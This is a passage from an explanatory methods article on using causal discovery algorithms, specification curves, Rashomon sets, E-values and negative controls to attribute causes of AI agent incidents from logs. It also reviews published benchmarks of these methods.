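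Suppose a coin toss sets autonomy to +1 or −1, and session length equals autonomy plus a second, independent toss of +1 or −1. Predicting length from autonomy leaves an error equal to the second toss, which is independent of autonomy. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of autonomy is half the length. The error is always zero when length is 2 or −2, but it is +1 or −1 when length is 0. This error is uncorrelated with length but still depends on it, which shows that this is the wrong direction. If the variables were normally distributed, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so it would not reveal which direction is right.

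Additive noise models apply the same check to curved relationships, again assuming that the noise is added on and independent of the cause. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* shows that even a linear model with normal noise has a single identifiable graph if every variable has the same noise variance. That condition depends on the units of measurement. It cannot hold in the company's standardised data, because a variable without causes has a noise variance of 1 and any variable with a cause has less.

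These methods are poorly suited to harm scores. Most sessions score zero, reviewers use only a handful of levels, and the spread of the scores probably grows with the risk. Each of these can make the errors depend on the predictor, whichever variable is treated as the cause. If the company used only LiNGAM to choose the direction of the arrow between autonomy and length, it would be settling an open causal question with an assumption about noise that it has even less reason to believe.

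### Using time order

Time order is usually the easiest way to shrink an equivalence class. In the example, it reduced the six graphs to two. An analyst can sort the variables into tiers, such as settings fixed before the session, events during it and harm afterwards, and forbid arrows from later tiers to earlier ones. Averin and colleagues found that all six software packages they compared accept such prior knowledge for the PC algorithm.

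The tiers should follow the order in which things happened, not the order in which they were recorded. Reviewers score harm after the session ends, but the harm may occur partway through. If an agent deletes a database and the user then spends an hour repairing the damage, the harm has lengthened the session, and the assumption that Y comes last is false. Cutting sessions off before the harm, as recommended earlier for labelling transcripts, would avoid this problem.

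Measuring autonomy earlier could also settle the direction of the arrow between A and L. If the company uses the level of autonomy at the start of the session instead of the average, session length cannot affect it. This rules out tired users as an explanation, but the size of the task may still influence both variables, because time order does not rule out hidden common causes.

Repeated events create loops, which the algorithms do not allow. For example, a harmful session may lead a customer to restrict autonomy in the next one. Using separate variables for each session, such as "harm in the last session" and "autonomy in this session", turns the loop into a sequence.

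Analysts should be more careful with required arrows than with forbidden ones. Ejaz and Bareinboim note that if GES starts from a graph containing a mistaken edge, the search may never remove that edge. In LGES, prior beliefs only affect which edges the search tries first, and it inserts an edge only if the data support it. This is a good way to treat an engineer's hunch about what causes incidents, whereas a fact about timing should be a firm rule.

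### Rare incidents

The example used a harm score with a wide range of values. Many companies record only whether an incident occurred, and very few of their records show one. Causal discovery works especially poorly on such data.

Suppose half of 2,000 sessions have broad permissions, which double the risk of an incident from 1% to 2%. We would expect 20 incidents with broad permissions and 10 without, a correlation of only 0.04. A test at the 5% level would miss this effect more than half the time, even without conditioning on other variables. GES would also leave out the edge between permissions and incidents, because adding it would raise the log-likelihood by 1.7 but incur a BIC penalty of 3.8. The company would need about 5,000 sessions, with 75 incidents, before BIC favoured including the edge.

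Holding other variables fixed makes this much worse. The standard tests for categorical variables compare counts within each combination of the other variables' values. Three variables with four levels each make 64 combinations, so the 30 incidents would average less than one per combination. PC removes any edge where it can't detect a dependence, so its graph tends to show few or no causes for a rare outcome.

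Choosing a different test helps a little. Regression-based tests can combine a yes-or-no outcome with continuous features, and they need less data if their assumptions about the shape of the relationship are right. Cutting continuous variables into categories is simpler but can create false edges. If autonomy affects harm only through session length, the two remain associated after controlling for whether a session is "long" or "short", because length still varies within each category. IDA was built for continuous variables but has a version for all-binary data, according to *Estimating causal effects of time-dependent exposures on a binary endpoint* (2018). That version still needs an estimated graph to start from.

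Case-control sampling solves the shortage of incidents for logistic regression, but it can mislead causal discovery by creating correlations between features. In the earlier sample of 1,000 incidents and 4,000 controls, 60% of incidents and 30% of controls involved broad permissions. Suppose a missing sandbox has the same percentages, and the two features are independent both among incidents and among controls. In the pooled sample they have a correlation of about 0.06, because both are more common among incidents, and incidents make up a fifth of the sample instead of one in 10,000. With 5,000 records, that is more than four standard errors from zero. Holding fixed whether an incident occurred removes the correlation, so PC records the incident as the features' separating set. Step 3 then prevents PC from drawing arrows from both features into the incident, even if both cause incidents.

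It is safer for the company to run causal discovery on the controls alone, which represent ordinary use, to learn how the features relate to one another. It can then add incidents to the resulting graphs as the last variable, since they come last in time, and list the plausible adjustment sets. With each set, it can estimate each feature's effect on incidents by logistic regression. This gives a range of possible effects for each feature, as IDA does, and no feature drops out merely because incidents are rare.

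## How well causal discovery has performed

An analyst who draws a causal graph from incident logs usually can't check it against the true causes. The same is true in studies of AI systems, where researchers can at best test one or two arrows by experiment. Researchers who simulate data or deliberately break software know the true causes, so they can count a causal discovery algorithm's mistakes.

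### Abilities behind benchmark scores

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) looked for causal structure in the scores of over 1,500 language models on six benchmarks. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where most entries are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. The base model is a confounder, because a strong one tends to raise all the scores of the models built on it. Jin and colleagues therefore analysed the models built on each base model separately and looked for a causal structure that the groups shared.

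They assumed that the six scores are the same linear blends of three hidden abilities for every base model. They also assumed that the abilities affect one another linearly, along the same arrows in every group but with different strengths. Their algorithm first splits each group's scores into independent sources, which requires non-normal noise, as LiNGAM does. It then tries every way of matching the sources across groups and keeps the one that best fits a single graph. In the resulting graph, general reasoning affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics.

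Jin and colleagues had some choice in naming the abilities. Even with perfect data, the method cannot fully separate each ability from those before it in the causal order, so they chose the blends that best matched individual benchmarks. They also chose which base models to include. Of the eight most common, five had similar patterns of scores, and the graph fitted best after they dropped one of those five. They limit their causal conclusions to the remaining four. In a blog post on the same work, they report that when they added two more base models, the first ability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, but the arrow from instruction following to mathematics remained.

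Jin and colleagues tested that arrow with an intervention. They fine-tuned models on about 500 instructions from IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, and then measured the models' mathematics performance again.

| Base model | IFEval score, before and after | Mathematics score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% |
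| Gemma-2-9B (not one of the four) | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% |

The learned arrow has a strength of 0.27 for Llama-3-8B and 0.59 and 0.54 for the two Qwen models. If instruction-following ability rises by about one point for each point of IFEval score, all three models should have gained about 10 points in mathematics. The Qwen models gained 5 and 3, and Llama gained nothing. Training on the benchmark's own instructions may have raised the IFEval scores more than it raised the underlying ability, which would explain part of the shortfall. Even so, the experiment supports the arrow only for Qwen, and suggests that the graph's estimate of its strength is too high.

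The graph produced the useful hypothesis that some gains in mathematics after fine-tuning come from following the required format rather than from better reasoning. None of the six benchmarks measures safety, but the base model also confounds comparisons of refusal rates across fine-tuned models, and researchers could handle this in the same way.

### Fairness metrics and simulated driving

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) set some of the variables themselves in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, which gave them an advantage over the leaderboard study. They applied each of 12 methods for making a classifier fairer to varying shares of the data in three standard datasets, then learned graphs connecting these settings to measures of accuracy, fairness and robustness. Two fairness metrics, average odds difference and the Theil index, appeared most often as the causes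 of trade-offs.

Ji and colleagues report that the learned graphs agree well with expert knowledge. This is reassuring about the obvious arrows, but analysts need an algorithm mainly for the arrows that experts disagree about. It is also unclear what an arrow from one metric to another means. Accuracy and fairness metrics such as the Theil index are calculated from the same predictions, so a developer cannot change the Theil index without changing the predictions. An arrow from a fairness method to a metric does describe something a developer can do. But the researchers set the methods themselves, so they could estimate those effects by comparing settings, without learning a graph.

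Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, use learned graphs to find traffic scenarios in which Baidu's Apollo driving system crashes or fails to reach its destination. After each simulated drive, their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, learns a graph from snapshots of the surrounding traffic, the car's actions and any such violation. It then alters the vehicles that seem to have had the largest effects and runs the simulation again. Causal-Fuzzer needed 32.1 scenarios on average to find the first violation, against 71.5 for the best competing method. It also found a greater variety of violations (98.4 against 42.4), but this comparison favours Causal-Fuzzer because variety is defined partly by the graphs it learns.

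A search like this can succeed even with a somewhat inaccurate causal graph, because picking the wrong vehicle wastes only one simulation. But a company that blames the wrong feature for an incident may leave the real cause in place for months.

Analysts sometimes defend an effect estimated from a learned graph with refutation tests. One test replaces the supposed cause with random numbers and checks that the effect disappears. Another repeats the analysis on random subsets of the data and checks that the estimate barely changes. Failing either test reveals a fragile estimate or a coding mistake, but a false effect can pass both. In the invented logs where task difficulty produced the whole link between broad permissions and harm, random permissions would have no link to harm, and random subsets of the real sessions would all contain the same spurious link. For a driving scenario, analysts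 can run a much better test by deleting the suspect vehicle from the simulation and running it again.

### Faults injected on purpose

Cloud software is a harder test of causal discovery, with a known answer. Many online services consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that call one another. When one fails, the problem spreads to others, and engineers want to know where it began. A popular approach is to learn a causal graph from measurements such as processor load and response time, then use a second algorithm to identify the most likely source.

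In *Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference*, Pham, Ha and Zhang (2024) compared 21 methods for finding the origin of a failure. They ran three demonstration systems under simulated traffic and injected five types of fault, such as a memory leak or a network delay, into five services in each system. For every failure, each method ranked the services by how likely they were to be the origin. The score is the probability that the faulty service is among the top k in the ranking, averaged over k from 1 to 5, so 1 is perfect. They also included a method that guesses at random, which they believe no earlier evaluation had done.

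The table gives the range of scores across the five fault types for two of the systems.

| Method | Online Boutique (12 services) | Train Ticket (64 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.24–0.26 | 0.06–0.08 |
| PC, then PageRank | 0.15–0.38 | 0.07–0.15 |
| FCI, then PageRank | 0.22–0.40 | 0.00–0.22 |
| A fast version of GES, then PageRank | 0.26–0.28 | 0.04–0.11 |
| CausalRCA, a neural graph learner | 0.52–0.98 | 0.11–0.53 |
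| NSigma, no graph | 0.67–1.00 | 0.61–0.96 |
| NSigma, told the wrong time | 0.16–0.55 | 0.00–0.12 |
| BARO, no graph | 0.67–1.00 | 0.66–0.96 |
| BARO, told the wrong time | 0.60–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |

The pipelines built on PC, FCI and GES did little or no better than guessing. NSigma, which only measures how many standard deviations each measurement has moved since the failure began, easily beat them. However, an error of 60 seconds in the failure's start time ruined its accuracy. BARO makes a similar comparison using medians and interquartile ranges, and the same error hardly affected it.

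Part of the poor performance comes from the second step, PageRank, which Google designed to rank web pages. It scores a service by the arrows connected to it and does not estimate any effect. But Pham and colleagues also tested the graphs alone on simulated data, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the arrows. In one set of simulations with 10 variables, PC scored 0.49, or 0.65 when the direction of the arrows was ignored. With 50 variables, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.47. A company logging 50 settings and measurements per session should therefore expect many wrong arrows in its graph.

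The simple methods are well suited to injected faults because each fault has a single origin, begins at a definite moment and makes some measurement jump. An agent that deletes the wrong file once in 10,000 sessions causes no such jump. But when a company sees a sudden rise in incidents, comparing every logged variable before and after the rise is quicker than learning a causal graph and, on this evidence, more likely to find the source.

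Despite these results, *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), a thesis that incorporates the evaluation, describes causal inference as a dominant paradigm in the field. *RCAEval* (2024) offers a larger test set, with 735 failures and 11 types of fault.

Engineers can also skip causal discovery when they already know how a system's components connect. IBM's monitoring product Instana uses the recorded paths of requests to infer which component's failure would best explain which requests failed. *Causal AI-based Root Cause Identification* (Jha, Rahane and colleagues, 2025) reports that Instana's developers found the root cause in about 90% of cases in internal experiments. An agent's log of tool calls is a similar record of paths. But Instana's simplified model treats each component as either healthy or failed, which suits a crashed database better than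 a language model that occasionally gives bad advice.

### Eighteen methods on 1,200 simulated systems

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. It contains 1,200 simulated systems with known causal graphs: 1,000 generated at random, 100 that imitate operational processes in areas such as cybersecurity, healthcare and credit, and 100 that contain scientific formulas. Most methods received 1,000 rows of data from each system and had to return the arrows in its graph.

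Seven of the 18 methods used a neural network that their developers had pretrained on many simulated systems so that it could propose a graph for a new dataset directly. As a control, Li and colleagues included a method that puts the variables in random order and regresses each variable on the ones before it. The table shows F1 scores for some of the methods on purely observational data.

| Method | Random systems | Operational processes | Scientific formulas |
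|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GIES, an extension of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.62 could mean that 62% of the arrows the method draws are right and that it finds 62% of the true ones. That is far better than the control, but too unreliable for anyone to act on a single arrow.

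Scores for directed arrows penalize PC for leaving some directions open. PC also draws far fewer false arrows than the control. On the operational processes, it made about 34 errors per graph, counting missing, extra and reversed arrows, compared with 93 for the control. But the correct graphs have between 25 and 67 arrows each, so a graph with no arrows would have between 25 and 67 errors.

For systems with 30 variables, most of the improvement from adding more data of the same kind came between 100 and 1,000 rows, and scores improved little after about 2,000. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 rows with data from interventions raised GIES's score from 0.47 to 0.52 on the scientific systems, but left it at 0.48 on the random ones.

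The ranking changed on real data. Across 13 public datasets with published graphs, FoundCause fell to 0.21, while CDFM led with 0.39 and TabCausal followed with 0.34. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the published graphs, which come from experts or earlier experiments and have not been independently verified. But the new ranking also fits a concern that Li and colleagues raise about pretrained methods. A network trained on many simulated systems may do well on new simulated ones because they resemble its training data, but a company's logs may not resemble that data.

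### How a simulation can give away the answer

Simulated data can also contain clues that have nothing to do with causation. Suppose that in a simulation, autonomy affects session length, which in turn affects harm, and each variable equals its cause plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Autonomy then has a variance of 1, session length 2 and harm 3, because noise accumulates along the chain. An algorithm could recover the graph by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each on the earlier ones.

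If the programmer converts session length from hours to minutes, its variance increases by a factor of 3,600. Session length moves to the end of the variance order, and the same algorithm gives the result that harm causes long sessions. The causal relationships are unchanged, but the variance order no longer matches them.

Researchers call this property varsortability. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that a method can do well on a benchmark by exploiting how the data was generated. Variances in real logs depend largely on the units engineers chose, so there is no reason to expect a method that relies on them to work there. An analyst can check for this problem by standardising every variable and rerunning the algorithm. The usual PC test uses only correlations, which do not depend on units, so its graph will not change. If another algorithm's graph changes, the units were influencing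 the arrows.

Scores also depend on which simulator produced the data. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a method called RCD scored 0.89 on 10-variable data from its own developers' simulator and 0.28 on data from a rival simulator, where guessing scored 0.30. BARO scored 0.22 on the first and 0.92 on the second. Testing a new algorithm only on its developers' own simulations therefore gives little idea of how well it would work on incident logs.

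### Language models as investigators

The simplest way to use a language model for causal discovery is to give it a description of which variables are correlated and ask which causal claims follow. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that models trained and prompted in common ways cannot reliably distinguish causal graphs whose descriptions are nearly identical. Their proof assumes that training barely changes the model's internal representations. To get around this limit, they ask a model many small questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another, and combine the answers outside the model.

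The remedy provides weaker evidence than its name suggests, because nobody intervenes on anything and so the answers add no data. One of the paper's examples contrasts a chain, A → B → C, with a fork, A ← B → C. These belong to the same equivalence class, so correlations cannot distinguish them. On the paper's larger benchmark, the correct answer is always "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

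Agents that can run experiments have a better chance of identifying causes. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to simulated systems that resemble an online testing platform. Each model has a budget for observing cases or for running experiments, in which it sets variables in two randomly chosen groups and compares the results. It must then name the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. Variable names are random strings, so the model cannot rely on what it already knows about the subject.

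To find direct causes, an agent needs to run what Liu and colleagues call a controlled experiment, varying one candidate cause while holding the others fixed. On one set of 15 systems, two of six models ran about ten of these per attempt, and the other four ran at most one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none in 15 attempts even when the researchers showed it the true causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects.

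The models were much better at interpreting evidence than at collecting it. Sonnet 4.6 named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it was given results from controlled experiments on every candidate cause, but in 9 of 15 when the experiments left the other variables free to change. Across all the models, 94.5% of the errors whose source Liu and colleagues could identify came from the design of the experiments rather than from the reasoning afterwards.

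Increasing the spending budget 125-fold raised the share of exactly right answers from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. A written five-step procedure changed behaviour more. It led three models that had never run controlled experiments to run between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt, and they got 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems exactly right. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and got 100%.

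A short statistical script did about as well. It runs one controlled comparison for each candidate and applies a standard significance test. On the normal budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. A company with a short list of suspect features can write this procedure itself instead of relying on an agent to devise it.

The benchmark's task differs somewhat from the company's. To decide whether to narrow an agent's permissions, the company needs to know their total effect on harm, including any effect through extra tool calls. It should therefore randomise permissions and let the tool calls vary, which would count as an uncontrolled experiment under the benchmark. The simulated systems also have no hidden common causes, and the agent can try things in them that would be unacceptable with real customers.

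### Choosing experiments and checking an assumed graph

None of these studies runs an equivalence-class search, such as PC or GES, on records of AI incidents. The closest evidence comes from benchmark scores, simulated crashes and failing servers. It gives little reason to accept a learned graph as an account of what caused an incident, but it does support two more modest uses.

First, causal discovery can help a company decide what to test. The algorithms are better at finding which variables are connected than at finding which one causes the other. In another simulation by Pham and colleagues, which imitates microservices, the PC algorithm scored 0.75 when direction did not count and 0.45 when it did. A company with 40 candidate features and the capacity for five experiments could start with the features that remain connected to harm in the algorithm's output, and use the experiments to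 determine direction. Liu and colleagues based their budgets on a similar strategy, in which a cheap search through observational data screens the candidates and a controlled experiment tests each one that remains. A feature that the search screens out may still cause harm, especially if incidents are rare.

Causal discovery's tests can also expose mistakes in a graph drawn by hand. Suppose the company with the human-approval rule believes that only the stakes of a session determine whether it gets approval. Its graph then implies that, among high-stakes sessions, approval is unrelated to the user's experience. In the logs, new users had approval in 90% of their 4,000 high-stakes sessions, and experienced users in 73% of their 6,000. If the sessions are independent, this gap is about 20 standard errors from zero, so the graph is wrong. Perhaps experienced users have found a way to switch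 approval off. If experience also affects the risk of an incident, it is a confounder, and the earlier estimate that approval halves the risk needs adjusting for it.

This check doesn't require any incidents, so it works even when harm is very rare. It can only reject a graph, not confirm it, because equivalent graphs would pass the same tests, and a graph that omits a hidden cause of both approval and harm could pass them too.

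## Checking whether an attribution survives other reasonable analyses

Even an analyst with the right causal graph must decide what counts as an incident, which sessions to exclude and what kind of model to fit. Other competent analysts would decide differently, and an attribution that depends on these decisions is a weak basis for changing a system.

### How much analysts differ

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive association, and nine found no significant association. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of covariates.

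The full range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, and 24 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.02 and 1.48. Most teams found a modest positive association and differed over whether chance could explain it. Some intervals were less believable than the estimates. Two teams that treated all the records as independent reported intervals of 1.20 to 1.21 and 1.70 to 1.72, each of which excludes nearly every other team's estimate.

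Expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings of quality did not explain much of the variation. One dispute was over adjusting for players' leagues and clubs, which ten teams had done. The dataset listed each player's club when the data were compiled, which was often not the club he played for when he received the card. Looking up an agent's current permissions after an incident creates the same problem, because they may have changed since.

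Silberzahn and colleagues studied a single question, which may have been unusually contentious. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were less stable. Only 34% of the estimates fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% fell within 0.20.

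All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims but for less than a third of the observational ones. The lower figure is more relevant here because most incident attributions are observational. It may be too high, since Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose original results they could not reproduce.

### Listing the defensible specifications

A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. To draw a specification curve, an analyst runs every defensible specification and plots the estimates in order of size with their confidence intervals. Marks beneath each estimate show which choices produced it.

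Suppose the company that requires human approval for some agent sessions wants to check its estimate that approval halves the risk of an incident. It could:

- count only confirmed harm, or near misses as well;
- define approval as covering any action, or every risky action;
- take the stakes from staff labels, or from a new rating of each request;
- fit a logistic regression, or use weights;
- keep the first month of logs, or drop it.

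These choices make 32 specifications. Suppose the risk ratios run from 0.45 to 0.62 in the 16 that count only confirmed harm, and from 0.71 to 0.90 in the 16 that also count near misses. The definition of the outcome then matters more than the other four choices combined, and the company can look into why. An approver who rejects a dangerous command leaves a record of a near miss. If the same command runs in a session that doesn't require approval and does no damage, probably nobody records it. Counting near misses therefore makes approval look less protective than it is, which is a good reason to count only confirmed harm.

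Suppose a colleague adds a sixth choice, whether to hold fixed the number of destructive commands the agent executed. The list grows to 64 specifications, and the 32 new ones all give ratios near 1. Executed commands are a mediator, so holding their number fixed removes any effect of approval that passes through them. The company should leave the new specifications out, because they estimate a different effect and so are not evidence against the overall effect of approval.

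Experts sometimes disagree about which variables are mediators. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, proposes drawing a causal graph for each defensible view, running only the specifications that are valid under that graph, and reporting the results separately for each graph. One example is the effect of union membership on wages, where researchers dispute whether occupation is a confounder or a mediator. When Okubo pooled all the specifications, one estimate in five was negative and the effect looked fragile. But the estimate was positive and statistically significant under each of six rival graphs. The available data allowed no valid estimate under a seventh graph, in which occupation is a confounder before someone joins a union and a mediator afterwards.

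The company that could not tell whether autonomy lengthens sessions or long sessions raise autonomy should likewise report the two possible effects of autonomy on harm, 0.4 and 0.2, separately, because their average, 0.3, is wrong under either causal graph.

### Why counting specifications is not a vote

The share of estimates in a specification curve that support the claim depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. The company could add 16 less favourable estimates just by defining near misses in two ways. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) therefore does not treat specifications as a random sample, or their frequencies as probabilities. *IPMAN* (2026) cites a review which found that about a quarter of such analyses still focus more on pooled estimates than on individual specifications.

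Agreement among specifications is also weaker evidence than agreement among studies, because every specification reuses the same incidents. If the logs don't record an important confounder, all 32 estimates share the resulting bias.

The hard part is deciding which specifications to include. Okubo describes a dispute in political science in which a critic's rules left only 1,152 of 92,160 specifications. The original researchers replied that what counts as justified is contested. Both sides have a point, but many invalid specifications cannot outweigh a valid one.

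A more useful summary shows how much each analytic choice affects the conclusion. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) used AI agents to run 1,755 specifications for ten published studies. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of specifications with the original outcome definition and 2% of those with an alternative, so readers can focus their debate on how to define the outcome. Gao and Xiao also had one agent propose the options and another judge their validity before either could see any estimates. Human teams can take the same precaution.

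The list of analysis choices may still omit one that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study of AI analysts in which about a third of 1,120 recorded choices fell outside a fixed list of options, including one that changed the conclusion.

### Models that predict equally well

Analysts who rank features with a machine-learning model face a similar problem, because many models may predict incidents almost equally well while relying on different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given class whose expected error exceeds a reference model's by at most a chosen amount, ε.

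Suppose that half of 1,000 test sessions end in an unwanted action, and that approval and a sandbox are each switched off in 500 sessions, nearly always the same ones. A rule that predicts an unwanted action whenever approval is off makes 200 mistakes, and one that uses the sandbox instead makes 204. If ε is one percentage point, both rules are in the set. To measure how important approval is to each rule, the analyst shuffles the approval column. The first rule now makes about 500 mistakes, so approval's importance to it is 30 percentage points. The second rule doesn't use approval, so approval's importance to it is zero. An analyst who fitted only one of the rules would report its figure without learning that a similarly accurate rule gives a very different one.

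The analyst should therefore report each feature's lowest and highest importance across the set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) explains that a feature with a high minimum is important in every good model, and one with a low maximum is unimportant in all of them. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can list the whole set for decision trees and generalised additive models, but can only sample it for neural networks, so the true range for neural networks may be wider than the sampled one. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) shows that existing importance measures for these sets can change when the data change slightly, so the analyst should repeat the calculation on resampled data.

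Like SHAP values, these figures describe how models predict, so even a high minimum does not show that a feature causes incidents.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Neither of these checks can reveal a confounder that nobody recorded, but an analyst can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a feature has no effect, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of an incident by b. The factor is present in a share p of the sessions without the feature and is a times as common in those with it. The incident rate with the feature, divided by the rate without it, is then

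(1 + (b − 1)ap) / (1 + (b − 1)p)

This ratio grows with p. The largest possible p is 1/a, at which point every session with the feature has the hidden factor. Substituting 1/a for p gives the largest risk ratio that the factor could produce:

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that the same bound holds for any hidden confounder or group of confounders, binary or not. Hidden confounding can completely explain away an observed risk ratio RR only if B is at least RR.

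The E-value is the strength needed if a and b are equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, or E² − 2·RR·E + RR = 0. The solution greater than 1 is the formula in *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021):

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or 3.41. For a protective feature, the analyst first inverts the ratio, so the company's estimate of 0.5 for approval also has an E-value of 3.41. Carelessness, for example, could explain the whole estimate only if it were at least 3.41 times as common without approval as with it and multiplied the risk by at least 3.41, or if one factor were lower and the other sufficiently higher, such as 2.5 and 6. Carelessness would need to have these effects in addition to those of the stakes, which the company has already adjusted for.

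The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, as *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* describes. The company's interval of 0.37 to 0.64, which treats sessions as independent, gives an E-value of 2.50. The wider interval of 0.25 to 0.94, which allows for repeated sessions from 40 customers, gives only 1.32. Both intervals are for odds ratios, which are acceptable substitutes for risk ratios when fewer than 15% of cases have the outcome, according to *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*.

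An E-value does not show whether a confounder of the required strength exists, so it helps to compare it with the strength of a known confounder. In the company's logs, high stakes multiply the risk by 10 and are nearly five times as common with approval as without it. A hidden factor equally strong in the opposite direction would easily account for the apparent benefit of approval, so an E-value of 3.41 is less reassuring than it may seem.

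The E-value also accounts only for confounding. In the archive that kept only a tenth of the uneventful unapproved sessions, approval's apparent benefit in high-stakes sessions has an E-value of about 29. The value is that high mostly because of the retention rule. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also notes that this kind of analysis works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, so a harm score with many levels needs a different method.

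### Outcomes the feature cannot affect

Negative controls can provide direct evidence of hidden confounding. The analyst repeats the analysis with an outcome that the feature cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. If the feature is human approval, a suitable outcome might be outages in customers' systems that the agents never interact with.

Suppose that, after adjustment for stakes, customers who use approval have 30% fewer of these outages. Approval did not cause this difference, so these customers are probably more careful in general. If carefulness reduces agent incidents by the same proportion, the risk ratio for approval itself is about 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71, and approval prevents 29% of incidents instead of 50%. This correction is rough because carefulness may affect outages and agent incidents to different degrees.

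A placebo test can rule out many of the specifications that support a conclusion in a specification curve. In the study that Gao and Xiao call Paper J, the published conclusion held in 91 of 192 specifications. Gao and Xiao then looked for the effect in data from before it could have occurred, and only one of the 91 passed this placebo test.

An analyst can also keep the outcome and change the feature. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* examined whether the shingles vaccine lowers the risk of dementia and repeated the analysis with the flu vaccine. If healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated, both vaccines should appear protective.

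Finding no association with a negative control is reassuring only if the suspected confounder also affects the control and the control is common enough for the analyst to detect a difference. For example, how often a customer forgets passwords might have little to do with how carefully they plan risky work.

### Whether the arrows recur

Causal discovery needs further checks because algorithms such as PC and GES return a graph without confidence intervals. To see how much the graph depends on sampling noise, the analyst randomly draws sessions from the original dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, then reruns the algorithm. After several hundred repetitions, the analyst reports how often each pair of variables is joined and how often the arrow points each way. If the sessions come from a small number of customers, the analyst should draw customers instead and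 include all of each customer's sessions.

In the earlier example, autonomy and harm have a correlation of 0.2 when session length is held fixed. The table shows roughly how often PC would include an edge between them.

| Sessions | 5% significance level | 1% significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 28% |
| 400 | 98% | 93% |

With 100 sessions, the edge has a roughly even chance of appearing. Its presence also depends on the penalty in GES, which omits the edge at the standard penalty but would include it at half that penalty. With 400 sessions, GES includes the edge even at double the standard penalty.

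As with the refutation tests described earlier, passing this check does not rule out a hidden common cause.

The last step is to compare causal discovery algorithms. *Determining Causality in Travel Mode Choice* (Chauhan, Riis and colleagues, 2022) ran four of them on 21,618 trips in the New York area to learn why people drive, walk or use public transport. All four received the same background knowledge, for example that a trip cannot affect the traveller's age.

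| Algorithm | Edges |
|---|---|
| FCI | 16 |
| PC | 31 |
| FGES, a fast version of GES | 36 |
| DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM | 91 |

DirectLiNGAM drew more than five times as many edges as FCI. All four algorithms found that trip distance and the number of vehicles owned directly affect whether people walk and whether they use public transport. No direct cause of driving appeared in all four results.

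The links that all four algorithms found are the best candidates for further study, but the algorithms can all make the same mistake. For example, all four drew a link from race to the number of vehicles owned. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that race stands in for social and economic factors missing from the data, and do not interpret it as the cause.

They chose DirectLiNGAM's graph because it fitted the data best. This is weak support, since a graph with more edges can usually match the observed correlations more closely. The Bayesian information criterion should penalise the extra edges, but the value reported for this graph, about −3 × 10¹⁶, looks like a numerical failure, since the other graphs' values ranged from 210 to 467. DirectLiNGAM also assumes continuous variables, and these were binary or ordinal. An analyst of incident data would do better to report the edges that several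 algorithms share and list the rest as unresolved.

### When AI agents do the analysis

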